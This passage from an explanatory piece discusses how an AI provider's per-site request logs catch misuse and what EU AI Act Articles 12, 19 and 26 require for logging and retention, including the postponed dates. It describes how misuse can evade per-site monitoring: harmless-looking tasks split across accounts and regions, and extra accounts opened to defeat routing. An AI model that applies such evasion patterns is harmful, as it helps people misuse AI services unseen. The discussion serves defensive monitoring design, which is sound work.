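Each site can also lower its own limit while the logs are separate, much as sites divide a usage limit. If three sites together count at least 100 suspicious requests, at least one of them must have counted at least 34. With a local limit of 34, every site would flag account 311 after 25.5 minutes, almost as soon as the merged log would. The lower limit would also cause more false alarms. For example, a security researcher who makes 50 suspicious requests an hour in Dublin and none elsewhere would now trigger a review.

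Lower limits don't help if the misuse consists of different tasks. One account could ask in Virginia for a list of a hospital's staff, a second in Dublin for a convincing email about a software update, and a third in Singapore for a program that copies files to another computer. All three requests have innocent uses. Only someone with all three logs could see that the accounts share a payment card. NIST has a control for comparing records from different repositories, but the comparison can't be made until the records have arrived.

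One partial remedy is to send all of an account's requests to the same site whenever possible, so that one local log holds the account's full history. Attackers can get round this by opening more accounts.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for remote biometric identification. Many ordinary chatbots are not in this class. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

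Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of two other articles, which cover how long logs must be kept. Under Article 19, providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months of full entries from Singapore would take up about 3.2 petabytes. Operating in Singapore wouldn't exempt the company, because the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

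None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in a regulation of July 2026:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

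The regulation also lets the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

None of the three articles specifies how soon a site must copy its log elsewhere, how many entries a company may lose, or what the system should do when it can't record. If the Singapore site burned down with six hours of entries not yet copied elsewhere, the company could argue that those logs were no longer under its control. A regulator might reply that Article 12 requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, which a single copy of the log doesn't provide.

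The Act also does not explicitly require a system to stop when logging fails. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, but it does not specify whether a missing log is such a reason.
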